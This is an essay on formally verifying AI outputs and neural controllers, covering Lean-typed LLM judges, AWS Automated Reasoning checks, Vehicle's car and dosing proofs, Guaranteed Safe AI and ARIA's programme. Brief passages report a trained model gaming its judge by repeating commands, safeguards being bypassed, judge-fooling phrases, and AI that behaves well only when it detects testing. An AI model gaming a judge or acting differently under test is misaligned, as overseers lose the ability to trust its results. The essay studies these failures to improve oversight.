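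Suppose somebody asks how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024. The application retrieves records from a statistical database, including one with the official figure of 5.7%. When the model writes a number, it attaches the identifier of a record. The program that displays the answer looks up the record, compares the two numbers under a chosen policy, and shows a "verified" badge only if they match. The model can't fake a badge by writing a check mark, because the display program ignores such text. Numbers without an identifier appear without a badge. Solatorio states the main guarantee as a theorem:

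```text
Verified(t)  →  ∃ c ∈ C,  R(t, c; Π) = 1
```

If number `t` has a badge, some record `c` in the retrieved set `C` matches it under policy `Π`. The policy may require exact equality or allow rounding, abbreviations such as "K" for thousands, or a tolerance for numbers introduced by "about".

These policies need as much care as any other specification. Solatorio's introduction gives 6% instead of 5.7% as an example of a model's error, but a later example accepts 6 under a policy of rounding to whole numbers. The formal definition is looser still, because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. In Lean, with growth in tenths of a percent:

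```lean
structure Claim where
  entity : String
  year   : Nat
  tenths : Nat

def nearest (tenths : Nat) : Nat := (tenths + 5) / 10

structure Figure (store : List Claim) where
  shown  : Nat
  source : Claim
  stored : source ∈ store
  close  : nearest shown = nearest source.tenths

def gdp : Claim := ⟨"Philippines", 2024, 57⟩
def wrong : Figure [gdp] := ⟨64, gdp, by simp, by decide⟩
```

A `Figure` consists of a number to display, a record, a proof that the record is in the database, and a proof that the displayed number and the record match after rounding. Lean accepts `wrong`, which displays 6.4% for a record of 5.7%, because both round to 6. Lean would reject `wrong` if the type required the displayed number to equal the rounded record.

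Even with exact equality, the check covers only the number, not the sentence around it. A model could write that unemployment in the Philippines was 5.7%, attach the record for economic growth, and get a badge. A reader who opened the record's details would see the mistake, but many won't. Solatorio acknowledges that the method doesn't establish that the data are true or the reasoning sound, and warns that users may take a badge as approval of the whole answer.

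Matching numbers to records works best where an authority publishes the figures and a misquotation could do serious harm, as with the dose of a drug. It can't check an answer that isn't in any database, or advice such as whether a patient should take the drug.

### Claims translated into logic

To check whole sentences, a system has to represent what they mean. Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon's Bedrock service, does this for answers about a company's rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a company's policy contains logical rules and a list of variables the rules can use. AI models translate a question and its answer into logic, and the service then checks whether the translation agrees with the rules. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper about checking financial answers, reports that the approach uses SMT-LIB, a standard language for SMT solvers.

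In AWS's demonstration, a passenger at the airport asks whether they can correct a misspelled surname there in person. The proposed answer is that passengers may change names at any time, even at the airport, and the service marks it as invalid. Suppose the rule is that nobody can change a name at the airport. A Lean version of the check could be:

```lean
structure Claims where
  nameChange : Bool
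  atAirport  : Bool
  allowed    : Bool

def Obeys (c : Claims) : Prop :=
  c.nameChange = true → c.atAirport = true → c.allowed = false

example : ¬ Obeys ⟨true, true, true⟩  := by simp [Obeys]
example : Obeys ⟨false, true, true⟩ := by simp [Obeys]
```

In the first example, the model translates the answer correctly, and the proof shows that it breaks the rule. In the second, the model doesn't count fixing a misspelling as a name change, so the rule doesn't apply and the same English answer passes. Both proofs are valid. If the answer also promised that the change was free, neither translation would include the promise, because the policy has no variable for fees.

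The check's guarantee that an answer agrees with the rules therefore holds only if the translation is right and the rules are what the company intended. It also covers only claims that the variables can express. The check still offers much more than a schema, because it tests what the answer tells the passenger.

AWS has several protections against bad translations. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that the result is "translation ambiguous", instead of valid or invalid, if confidence in a translation falls below a threshold. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* lists another result, "impossible", for cases where a contradiction prevents any valid conclusion. In the Lean-Agent Protocol, by contrast, two conflicting rules would have allowed every action.

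AWS also advises companies to test the rules and the translation separately. A translation test compares the result for a sample question and answer with the expected one. But a wrong translation can still give the expected result. If the model always recorded passengers as being at the airport, it would pass the test above but give wrong results for passengers at home. Sankar and colleagues cite *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), which trains a model to detect translation errors that leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

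*Position* (2026), a paper on problems with strict constraints, draws a basic distinction between this arrangement and using a model as a judge. When a model translates and a sound checker decides, the checker still certifies everything it accepts, whereas soundness is only probabilistic when a model decides. The distinction holds when the formal statement is itself the product, as with a mathematical theorem. But a passenger reads the English sentence instead of the formula, so a translation error can mislead them as much as a judge's error would.

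### A model as the judge

Some requirements are also hard to translate. *Lean4Agent*, which writes agents' workflows in Lean, gives the example of whether there is enough evidence that a software fix is comprehensive. Each step of a workflow has preconditions and postconditions built from predicates. Ordinary programs can evaluate many of these, such as whether a text fits a schema. For requirements without a clear definition, the library has a predicate called `custom`. Lean checks that the variable `custom` refers to exists, and a language model later judges the rest from an explanation in English. Another predicate, `taskCompleted`, only marks what the step is meant to do, and nothing verifies it at run time.

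In the 12 workflows inspected by hand for the paper, Lean or another program could check 1,302 of the 1,460 predicates. The other 158 needed a model's judgement.

The same method can give Meijer's contract a judge. With `Safe` declared as `opaque` again, a program can release only the answers that the judge approves:

```lean
def release (approves : String → Bool)
    (trust : ∀ a, approves a = true → Safe a)
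    (a : String) : Option { a : String // Safe a } :=
  if h : approves a = true then some ⟨a, trust a h⟩ else none
```

`release` works like `mkRefund`, except that it calls the judge, `approves`, instead of comparing amounts. If the judge returns `true` for the answer `a`, `h` is a proof of this. `trust a h` is then a proof of `Safe a`, which the program returns with the answer.

Only `trust`, the assumption that every answer the judge approves is safe, connects the judge's approval to safety. This assumption hasn't been proved in Lean, so whoever uses `release` must supply it, in practice as an axiom. Nobody can refute the axiom in Lean, even after finding an approved answer that poisoned somebody, because `Safe` has no definition that the answer could violate.

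### An error rate behind a proof

Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, of which 100 are unsafe. The judge wrongly approves 5% of the unsafe answers and wrongly rejects 2% of the safe ones. The program then releases 9,702 safe answers and five unsafe ones, all with the same proof of safety. Removing 95 of the 100 unsafe answers is useful, but the theorem doesn't show that five remain or help anyone find them.

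Errors also accumulate when a conclusion depends on several judgements. The *Lean4Agent* workflows had about 13 judged predicates each. If a judge had an independent 5% chance of error on each predicate, about half of all runs would contain at least one wrong judgement, even if Lean combined the results correctly.

*Lean4AgenticRL*, a later paper that uses such predicates to train agents, checked 5,912 decisions about whether an agent had completed a stage of its work and found 4.84% of them wrong. The most common cause was that the judge had received only part of a long record. Another AI model did most of the checking, although the researchers reviewed a sample.

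The judge's error rate can rise when a model is rewarded for fooling it. In one experiment, researchers removed a penalty for pointless commands during training. The model soon learned to satisfy the judge with tricks such as repeating the same command, and it scored 49.4% on a set of software bugs, compared with 56.0% with the penalty. An attacker who finds a phrase that fools the judge can also reuse it, so an average error rate measured on ordinary questions may be far too low.

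### An axiom about every step

Before a workflow runs, a judge has nothing to look at. *Lean4Agent* therefore assumes that a model will do what each step asks if the step's preconditions hold. The paper prints this as a Lean axiom about all possible steps. In simplified form:

```lean
structure Step where
  pre  : String → Prop
  post : String → Prop

axiom llmExec (s : Step) (x : String) : s.pre x → ∃ y, s.post y

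theorem broken : False :=
  match llmExec ⟨fun _ => True, fun _ => False⟩ "" trivial with
  | ⟨_, h⟩ => h
```

`broken` uses a step whose postcondition is `False`, which no result can satisfy. The axiom asserts that such a result exists, so Lean can derive a contradiction from it. The printed original has the same fault, because its definition of a step also allows an impossible postcondition.

For a possible step, the axiom is too weak because it states only that a satisfactory result exists, not that the model will produce it. A better version would name the function that runs the model and assume success only for the particular steps of one workflow. The fault doesn't invalidate the paper's experiments, which measure how often agents succeed at real tasks.

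### Whether vague predicates are worth having

Those experiments are the best evidence that poorly defined predicates can still help. Workflows that passed Lean's consistency check solved an average of 58.3% of a set of hard software problems, compared with 43.5% for workflows that failed it. On questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. Each comparison used only three passing and three failing workflows, but five models ran them.

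In one failing workflow, for example, each step ran without memory of earlier ones, although the step that verified a fix needed details from the step that made it. Lean did not need a definition of good evidence to detect that no earlier step had passed on this evidence. After the researchers let the steps share their history, GPT-5.2 solved 62% of the problems, up from 52%. When asked to rate the workflows directly, GPT-5.5 gave zero to one that had passed Lean's check and eight to one that had failed.

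A vague predicate also keeps the judgement in one place. If the function that sends answers to users accepts only values of type `{ a : String // Safe a }`, and `release` is the only way to make one, no part of the program can bypass the judge. Developers know which component to test and can replace it without changing the rest. They can also move some of the judge's questions to an ordinary program, as with the penalty for pointless commands, most of which such a program could recognise.

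The main objection is that a proof can make a guess look certain. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a company's rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) also promises rigour but gives the feature's accuracy as "up to 99%". A valid proof has no accuracy rate, so the errors presumably come from translating prose into logic. A manager who remembers only the promised guarantees may stop reviewing answers.

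A more honest name would remove much of this danger without losing the benefits:

```lean
def Approved (judge : String → Bool) (a : String) : Prop :=
  judge a = true
```

With `Approved` in place of `Safe`, `release` no longer needs the assumption `trust`, because `h` is already the required proof. The type still prevents the program from skipping the judge, and no reader would think Lean had proved more than the judge's approval. Developers can then report the judge's error rate separately.

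### From answers to actions

Meijer proposes checking what an agent does instead of trying to prove that text is safe. The agent submits its plan as proof-carrying code, and a separate component runs the plan only after checking the proof. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a written version of the talk, gives a Lean example called `NoDeletion`. A plan can read files, delete files or finish with an answer. `NoDeletion` has cases for reading and finishing but none for deleting, so no plan that deletes a file can have a proof. Unlike `Safe`, this predicate has a definite meaning, but the guarantee still depends on the separate component doing only what the plan specifies.

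People can get such predicates wrong too. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer considers an agent that has to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. If the postcondition is only that these two files are gone, the agent can satisfy it by deleting every text file. The specification must also require that all other files remain unchanged.

Meijer regards offensive text as a lesser danger because words do nothing until a person acts on them. But people do act on answers, so the false replies that got past LeanGuard matter. A patient who takes the wrong dose because of such an answer is harmed even if the agent never calls a tool.

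## Vehicle and proofs about neural networks that control machines

When a neural network steers a car or sets the dose on a medical pump, its output takes effect at once, whereas a patient can question a chatbot's advice before acting on it. People care about physical rules, such as "the car stays on the road", but the network only computes output numbers from input numbers. A proof therefore has to connect the physical rule to those numbers.

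Vehicle is a specification language for connecting proofs about a neural network to proofs about the machine it controls. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues explain it in *Vehicle* (2024) with the example of a car in a crosswind. The language has dependent types, which track details such as the number of inputs a network has. Other programs do most of the proving. A solver built for neural networks checks the network, and a proof assistant such as Agda or Rocq handles the proofs about the car, the wind and the road.

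### A car in a crosswind

The car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide, so it must stay within 3 metres of the centre line. At each time step, a sensor measures its position across the road. A controller takes the current and previous readings and changes the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind never shifts by more than 1 metre per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. Boyer, Green and Moore published a proof for a conventional control program in 1990. In the new version, the controller is a neural network. The model of the car is:

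```text
new wind     = wind + shift
new position = position + velocity + new wind
new velocity = velocity + controller(new reading, old reading)
```

If the controller returned 0 and the wind held steady, the car would repeat its last sideways move. To bring the car back to the centre line, the controller has to cancel both the car's current position and that move. With a current reading `x` and a previous reading `y`, this takes an output of `y − 2x`. The network doesn't have to hit this value exactly. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, it has to satisfy:

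```text
|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25
```

The 1.25 metres are what remains of the 3 metres after everything else that can go wrong. The wind can push the car 1 metre further than expected. An error in the current reading counts twice, which makes up to 0.5 metres, and an error in the previous reading adds up to 0.25. In Lean, with distances in whole quarter metres, the argument for one time step is:

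```lean
def Good (ctrl : Int → Int → Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ x y : Int, -13 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 13 → -13 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 13 →
    -5 < ctrl x y + 2 * x - y ∧ ctrl x y + 2 * x - y < 5

theorem staysOn (ctrl : Int → Int → Int) (good : Good ctrl)
    (now before next e f shift : Int)
    (road   : -12 ≤ now ∧ now ≤ 12 ∧ -12 ≤ before ∧ before ≤ 12)
    (sensor : -1 ≤ e ∧ e ≤ 1 ∧ -1 ≤ f ∧ f ≤ 1)
    (wind   : -4 ≤ shift ∧ shift ≤ 4)
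    (move   : next = 2 * now - before + ctrl (now + e) (before + f) + shift) :
    -12 ≤ next ∧ next ≤ 12 := by
  have h := good (now + e) (before + f) (by omega) (by omega)
  omega
```

`e` and `f` are the errors in the two readings, and `omega` is a tactic for arithmetic on whole numbers. The theorem holds for every controller that satisfies `Good`, so its proof doesn't depend on the network's internal details. If the car starts at rest in the middle of the road, repeating the step covers a journey of any length. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, contrast this with automatic tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings. Those tools rarely cover more than a few hundred steps.

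Even this small specification differs from what a passenger would want. It treats the car as a point, so a car with its centre 3 metres from the centre line counts as "on the road" even though half its body is over the edge. To keep a car 2 metres wide fully on the road, its centre has to stay within 2 metres of the centre line, which reduces the network's tolerance from 1.25 metres to 0.25. The specification also allows the car to swerve from one edge of the road to the other at every step.

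### The embedding gap

The condition on the controller is in metres, but the network doesn't receive metres. Networks learn better when their inputs are on a common scale, so a small piece of code converts each reading from the range −4 to 4 into the range 0 to 1, by adding 4 and dividing by 8. Engineers call this conversion an embedding. A reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. For the network's raw inputs `a` and `b`, the condition turns into:

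```text
2.75 < output + 16a − 8b < 5.25     for a and b from 0.09375 to 0.90625
```

An expert on cars can't interpret these numbers. *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) shows how Vehicle uses them in two queries to Marabou, a solver for neural networks. Marabou searches for inputs that make the middle expression 2.75 or less, and for inputs that make it 5.25 or more. If it finds none, the network satisfies the condition. If it finds any, Vehicle converts them back into metres so that an engineer can see where the network fails.

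The complete proof has three parts:

```text
∀ h.  Φ(h) → Ψ(s(h))           any good controller keeps the car on the road
∀ g.  Ξ(g) → Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)      any network that meets the raw condition,
                               with its conversions, is a good controller
Ξ(f)                           this network meets the raw condition
```

Here `s` is the rest of the system, `e` converts the inputs and `u` converts the output back. In the car example, `u` changes nothing. People have long used proof assistants to prove statements like the first, and solvers can often settle the third. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to establish the second. Solvers aren't built to reason about arbitrary conversion code. In a proof assistant, somebody would have to write out the raw condition by hand, and for a network that reads images, that condition can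 involve tens of thousands of inputs.

Without a tool for this, engineers write the condition separately for training, for the solver and for the proof assistant, then check by eye that the versions match. If someone typed 5.75 instead of 5.25 in the solver's version, the solver would check the wrong condition, and the final theorem could be false. Vehicle generates all three versions from one text written in metres. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes Vehicle as the only existing attempt to support this step in a programming language.

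The training version is a formula that measures how badly a network violates the condition, and training tries to reduce that violation. This helps because networks often fail to learn such conditions from data alone. It doesn't guarantee that the trained network will meet the condition, so the solver still has to check it.

### Why the network stays outside the proof assistant

Putting the network into Agda or Rocq would remove the need to trust a solver. But according to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, while specialised solvers had verified some properties of networks with up to millions of neurons. Daggitt warns that just writing down a realistic network can crash a proof assistant. PyTorch, a standard library for building networks, has about 3,500 types of operation, while earlier attempts inside proof assistants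 supported three. Proof assistants also can't train networks or install them on the special chips that many machines use.

Vehicle therefore gives the proof assistant only the network's type and the condition that the solver checked. The Lean equivalent would be:

```lean
axiom network : Int → Int → Int
axiom checked : Good network
```

The only fact about `network` available in Lean is that it satisfies `Good`, which is all that `staysOn` requires. The command `#print axioms` would show that `staysOn` depends on `checked`. These two axioms can't produce a contradiction, because some function, such as `y − 2x`, satisfies `Good`. If the condition were impossible to satisfy, they could.

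In the Agda version, a command calls Vehicle whenever Agda checks the file, to confirm that the condition still holds. Running Marabou again would take too long, so Vehicle looks up the stored result and compares a fingerprint of the network's file with the one it recorded. If somebody has retrained the network since, the fingerprints differ and the proof fails.

Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, a page of its manual, lists some gaps in this protection. Agda may not detect a changed network until the user starts a new session. The Isabelle version doesn't check fingerprints. For Agda and Rocq, a user who exports a specification without naming the stored result gets a bare axiom, whether or not a solver has checked the network.

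### What the car proof takes for granted

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The wind shifts by at most 1 metre per step | The car comes out of a tunnel into a gale |
| Each sensor reading is within 0.25 metres | Snow covers the sensor |
| The car can change its sideways velocity by any amount | The tyres slip on ice |
| The network calculates with exact numbers | The car's chip rounds them |
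| Marabou is right that no counterexample exists | Marabou has a bug |
| The versions for Marabou and Agda mean the same | Vehicle has a bug |
| The car runs the network that Marabou checked | A garage installs an update |

Only the limits on the wind and the sensor appear as conditions in the theorem. The assumption about velocity is part of the model. If the car moves from one edge of the road to the other in a single step, the controller may have to change the car's sideways velocity by about 9 metres per step, which no real car could do.

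The proof treats the network's numbers as exact, but real networks round them to fit in 4 to 32 bits. Daggitt and colleagues call this mismatch an open problem and note that it has also caused errors in the solvers. An engineer could ask for a tolerance of 1.20 metres instead of 1.25 to leave 5 centimetres for rounding error, but someone would then have to prove that the total error never exceeds 5 centimetres.

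Certificates could remove the need to trust the solver. A certificate is a record of the solver's reasoning that a simpler program can check, much as Lean's kernel checks a proof term, and some solvers can produce one. Imandra, a commercial proof tool that Vehicle now supports, already has a verified checker for certificates from Marabou, though Vehicle doesn't use it yet. Vehicle's developers proved in Agda that its translations for training and for the solver agree. The 2026 paper supports the translation into proof assistants with only a pen-and-paper argument, which assumes that Vehicle's type checker is correct.

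### A proof about antibiotic doses

The 2026 paper also covers a medical device that gives repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The Rocq theorem is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, no matter how many doses the patient gets.

The network must keep the current concentration, plus the peak from the new dose, within the limit. This is enough because each dose in the model peaks before the next one is given, and what remains of it can then only decline. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines, mostly because the concentration changes continuously, which requires reasoning about derivatives. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof of its kind in a general-purpose proof assistant.

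The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and a single output, so it is no bigger than networks that people had already verified entirely inside proof assistants. The advance is that the theorem covers more of the system.

The guarantee covers only overdoses. A network that always chose a dose of zero would satisfy the published specification but leave the patient's infection untreated. This narrow scope is deliberate, because Daggitt and colleagues want engineers to design systems so that they can prove the critical limits and leave everything else to training. This works for a pump because doctors can see when a treatment isn't helping but may notice an overdose too late.

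The specification covers temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees and weights up to 100 kilograms, so it guarantees nothing for a heavier patient. The model treats the body as a single container of blood. The Rocq proof allows for different rates of absorption and elimination, but the solver checks the network only for particular rates and must be run again for a patient with other rates. Unlike the car theorem, this theorem makes no allowance for measurement error, because the concentration is calculated from earlier doses.

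### Guaranteed Safe AI

In the car example, equations describe the wind and the car, safety means staying within 3 metres of the centre, and Agda and Marabou check that the car meets this definition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same three components for AI systems generally, including ones more intelligent than people. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

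They argue for this because testing can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A more capable system might also behave well only while it detects that it is being tested. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the collapse rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory.

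They rank the options for each component by how much safety each would provide. World models range from a black-box simulator learned from data, at the bottom, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics, at the top. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete description of everything people might want. The car proof ranks high as verification, but its world model is a few handwritten lines.

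The most ambitious version is in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), where Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call for proofs that start from physics and cover a machine's sensors and chips as well as its software. They would also replace neural networks with ordinary programs where possible. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds. He also describes a small example in which software extracted an addition algorithm from a trained network as Python code, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that it adds all numbers correctly. Extracting a program avoids the size limits of network solvers, but it works only if the network has learned something that a short program can express. Nobody has extracted such a program for what a large language model does.

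### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such proofs will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious threats any time soon. One of his reasons resembles Fetzer's argument about physical machines. He adds that no engineered system in use today comes with a proof of its physical behaviour. Verification tools checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but not the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

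He also argues that the dangers people fear most are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, a model would have to simulate human bodies for years. In 2022, the best simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. The model would also need detailed data about its starting point. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes.

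Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. One of their replies is that a world model can describe a set of possibilities, without predicting everything, and require the AI to be safe in all of them. The car proof does this by assuming limits on the wind. They suggest treating human behaviour the same way. This works if a useful limit exists. A model that allowed every possible reaction to a chatbot's answer would include readers who respond to a harmless remark with violence, so almost no answer would be provably safe. A narrower model would have to assume how people react.

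Another reply is that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for `n` steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The value of ε has to come from observation, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the evidence for that value.

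They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But that model could be in a form that nobody can inspect. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every relevant effect.

Their most general reply, which resembles the one to Fetzer, is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and those assumptions are at least written down in a world model. This is the best argument for the method, but it doesn't answer Dickson's doubt about the word "guarantee".

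Dickson's example of DNA is less convincing. Some companies make DNA to order, and he assumes that a proof would have to show that a sequence can't harm anyone. A commenter on his post objects that the proposal included a much narrower rule, that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens. In Lean, this could be:

```lean
inductive Base where
  | A | C | G | T

structure DnaOrder (banned : List (List Base)) where
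  seq : List Base
  ok  : ∀ b ∈ banned, ¬ b <:+: seq
```

`b <:+: seq` means that `b` occurs in `seq` as an unbroken run. A program can check each order against the type quickly, without simulating a human body. The type doesn't protect against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, so biologists would still have to decide what to include. The examples suggest that a narrow rule is practical where experts can list the dangers in advance, and that Dickson is right about dangers nobody has described yet.

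Where nobody can write a world model by hand, an AI could learn one from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that people can analyse formally, and cites work on measuring the error from using a simpler model in place of the real environment. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate predictions alone don't make a model safe, because small errors can spread into unsafe decisions. Planning can make this worse, because a planner that searches for the best predicted outcome tends to pick actions whose results the model overestimates.

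### Harms that resist definition

Dickson's other main objection is to the safety specification. A guarantee that a chatbot never spreads misinformation would need a definition of misinformation, which is hard to write because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. Meijer's predicate `Safe` was left undefined because of the same difficulty.

Dalrymple and colleagues largely agree. They call "harm" a vague predicate with disputed cases, and note that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Replacing harm with something easier to measure is risky because a capable AI may find harmful actions that still score well. A rule that the AI must never give advice it believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

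One proposal is to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can define exactly what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is a much clearer rule about positions and speeds. Proving the rule still requires an assumption about how often the camera system misses a pedestrian, and engineers have to get that figure from tests.

They also consider specifications in which a neural network recognises a concept that people can't define. For example, a rule for a household robot might be an exact formula about anything the network classifies as a person. The proof would establish that the robot keeps away from whatever the network classifies this way, which might not include a child in an unusual costume.

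These replies mostly meet Dickson's objection for machines, but not for chatbots, where the harm arises in the minds and later actions of readers. Engineers already write safety specifications for aircraft, robots and medical devices, and Dickson himself expects formal methods to help make self-driving cars safer.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple put these ideas into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks from other AI agents. It hoped for guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

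ARIA changed the plan in November 2025, when it stopped selecting teams to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million went instead to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

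ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, and made cybersecurity its main focus. Existing projects on physical systems continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says the original plan relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, which events had since ruled out. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*'s revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

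ARIA's stated reasons for this shift are the speed of AI progress and the growing threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It doesn't present the shift as a concession to critics like Dickson, but the programme has moved towards the area where he thought verification worked best. A processor's manual defines what each instruction does, but there is no such manual for an economy or a human body. Software verification also has a record of success. In an American military programme, verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real systems such as a helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and other infrastructure.

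Dickson also predicted that AI would help with this work only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. He made an exception for finding proofs, which AI now does very well. His doubts about modelling and specification have held up better, and the Signal project showed that they apply even to software. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as AI takes over the proofs. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to help people examine both, such as showing them unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

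For systems too complex for an ordinary proof, Ammann proposes neural certificates. The idea comes from Lyapunov functions, which assign each state of a system a number, rather like its energy. If the number always falls as the system runs, the system settles down. Finding such a function by hand may be impractical for a power grid, but a neural network can learn one. The learned function can be wrong, so it has to be checked, which is easier than finding it. Daggitt and colleagues point out that existing work of this kind often leaves the certificate network unverified, and they suggest using Vehicle to verify it.

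Dickson's remaining objection is that nobody can easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Vehicle's fingerprint identifies a file on the developer's computer, not the network running in a particular car. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that reveals tampering, and Ammann lists this as a problem the programme still has to solve.

Ammann also wants monitors that check whether a running system's observations still fit the world model. In the car example, a monitor could estimate each shift in the wind from three successive sensor readings and the controller's last output. But sensor errors could make this estimate wrong by up to 1 metre. A shift of 1.5 metres, which breaks the theorem's assumption, could therefore look like a shift of 0.5 metres, and the monitor would raise no alarm.
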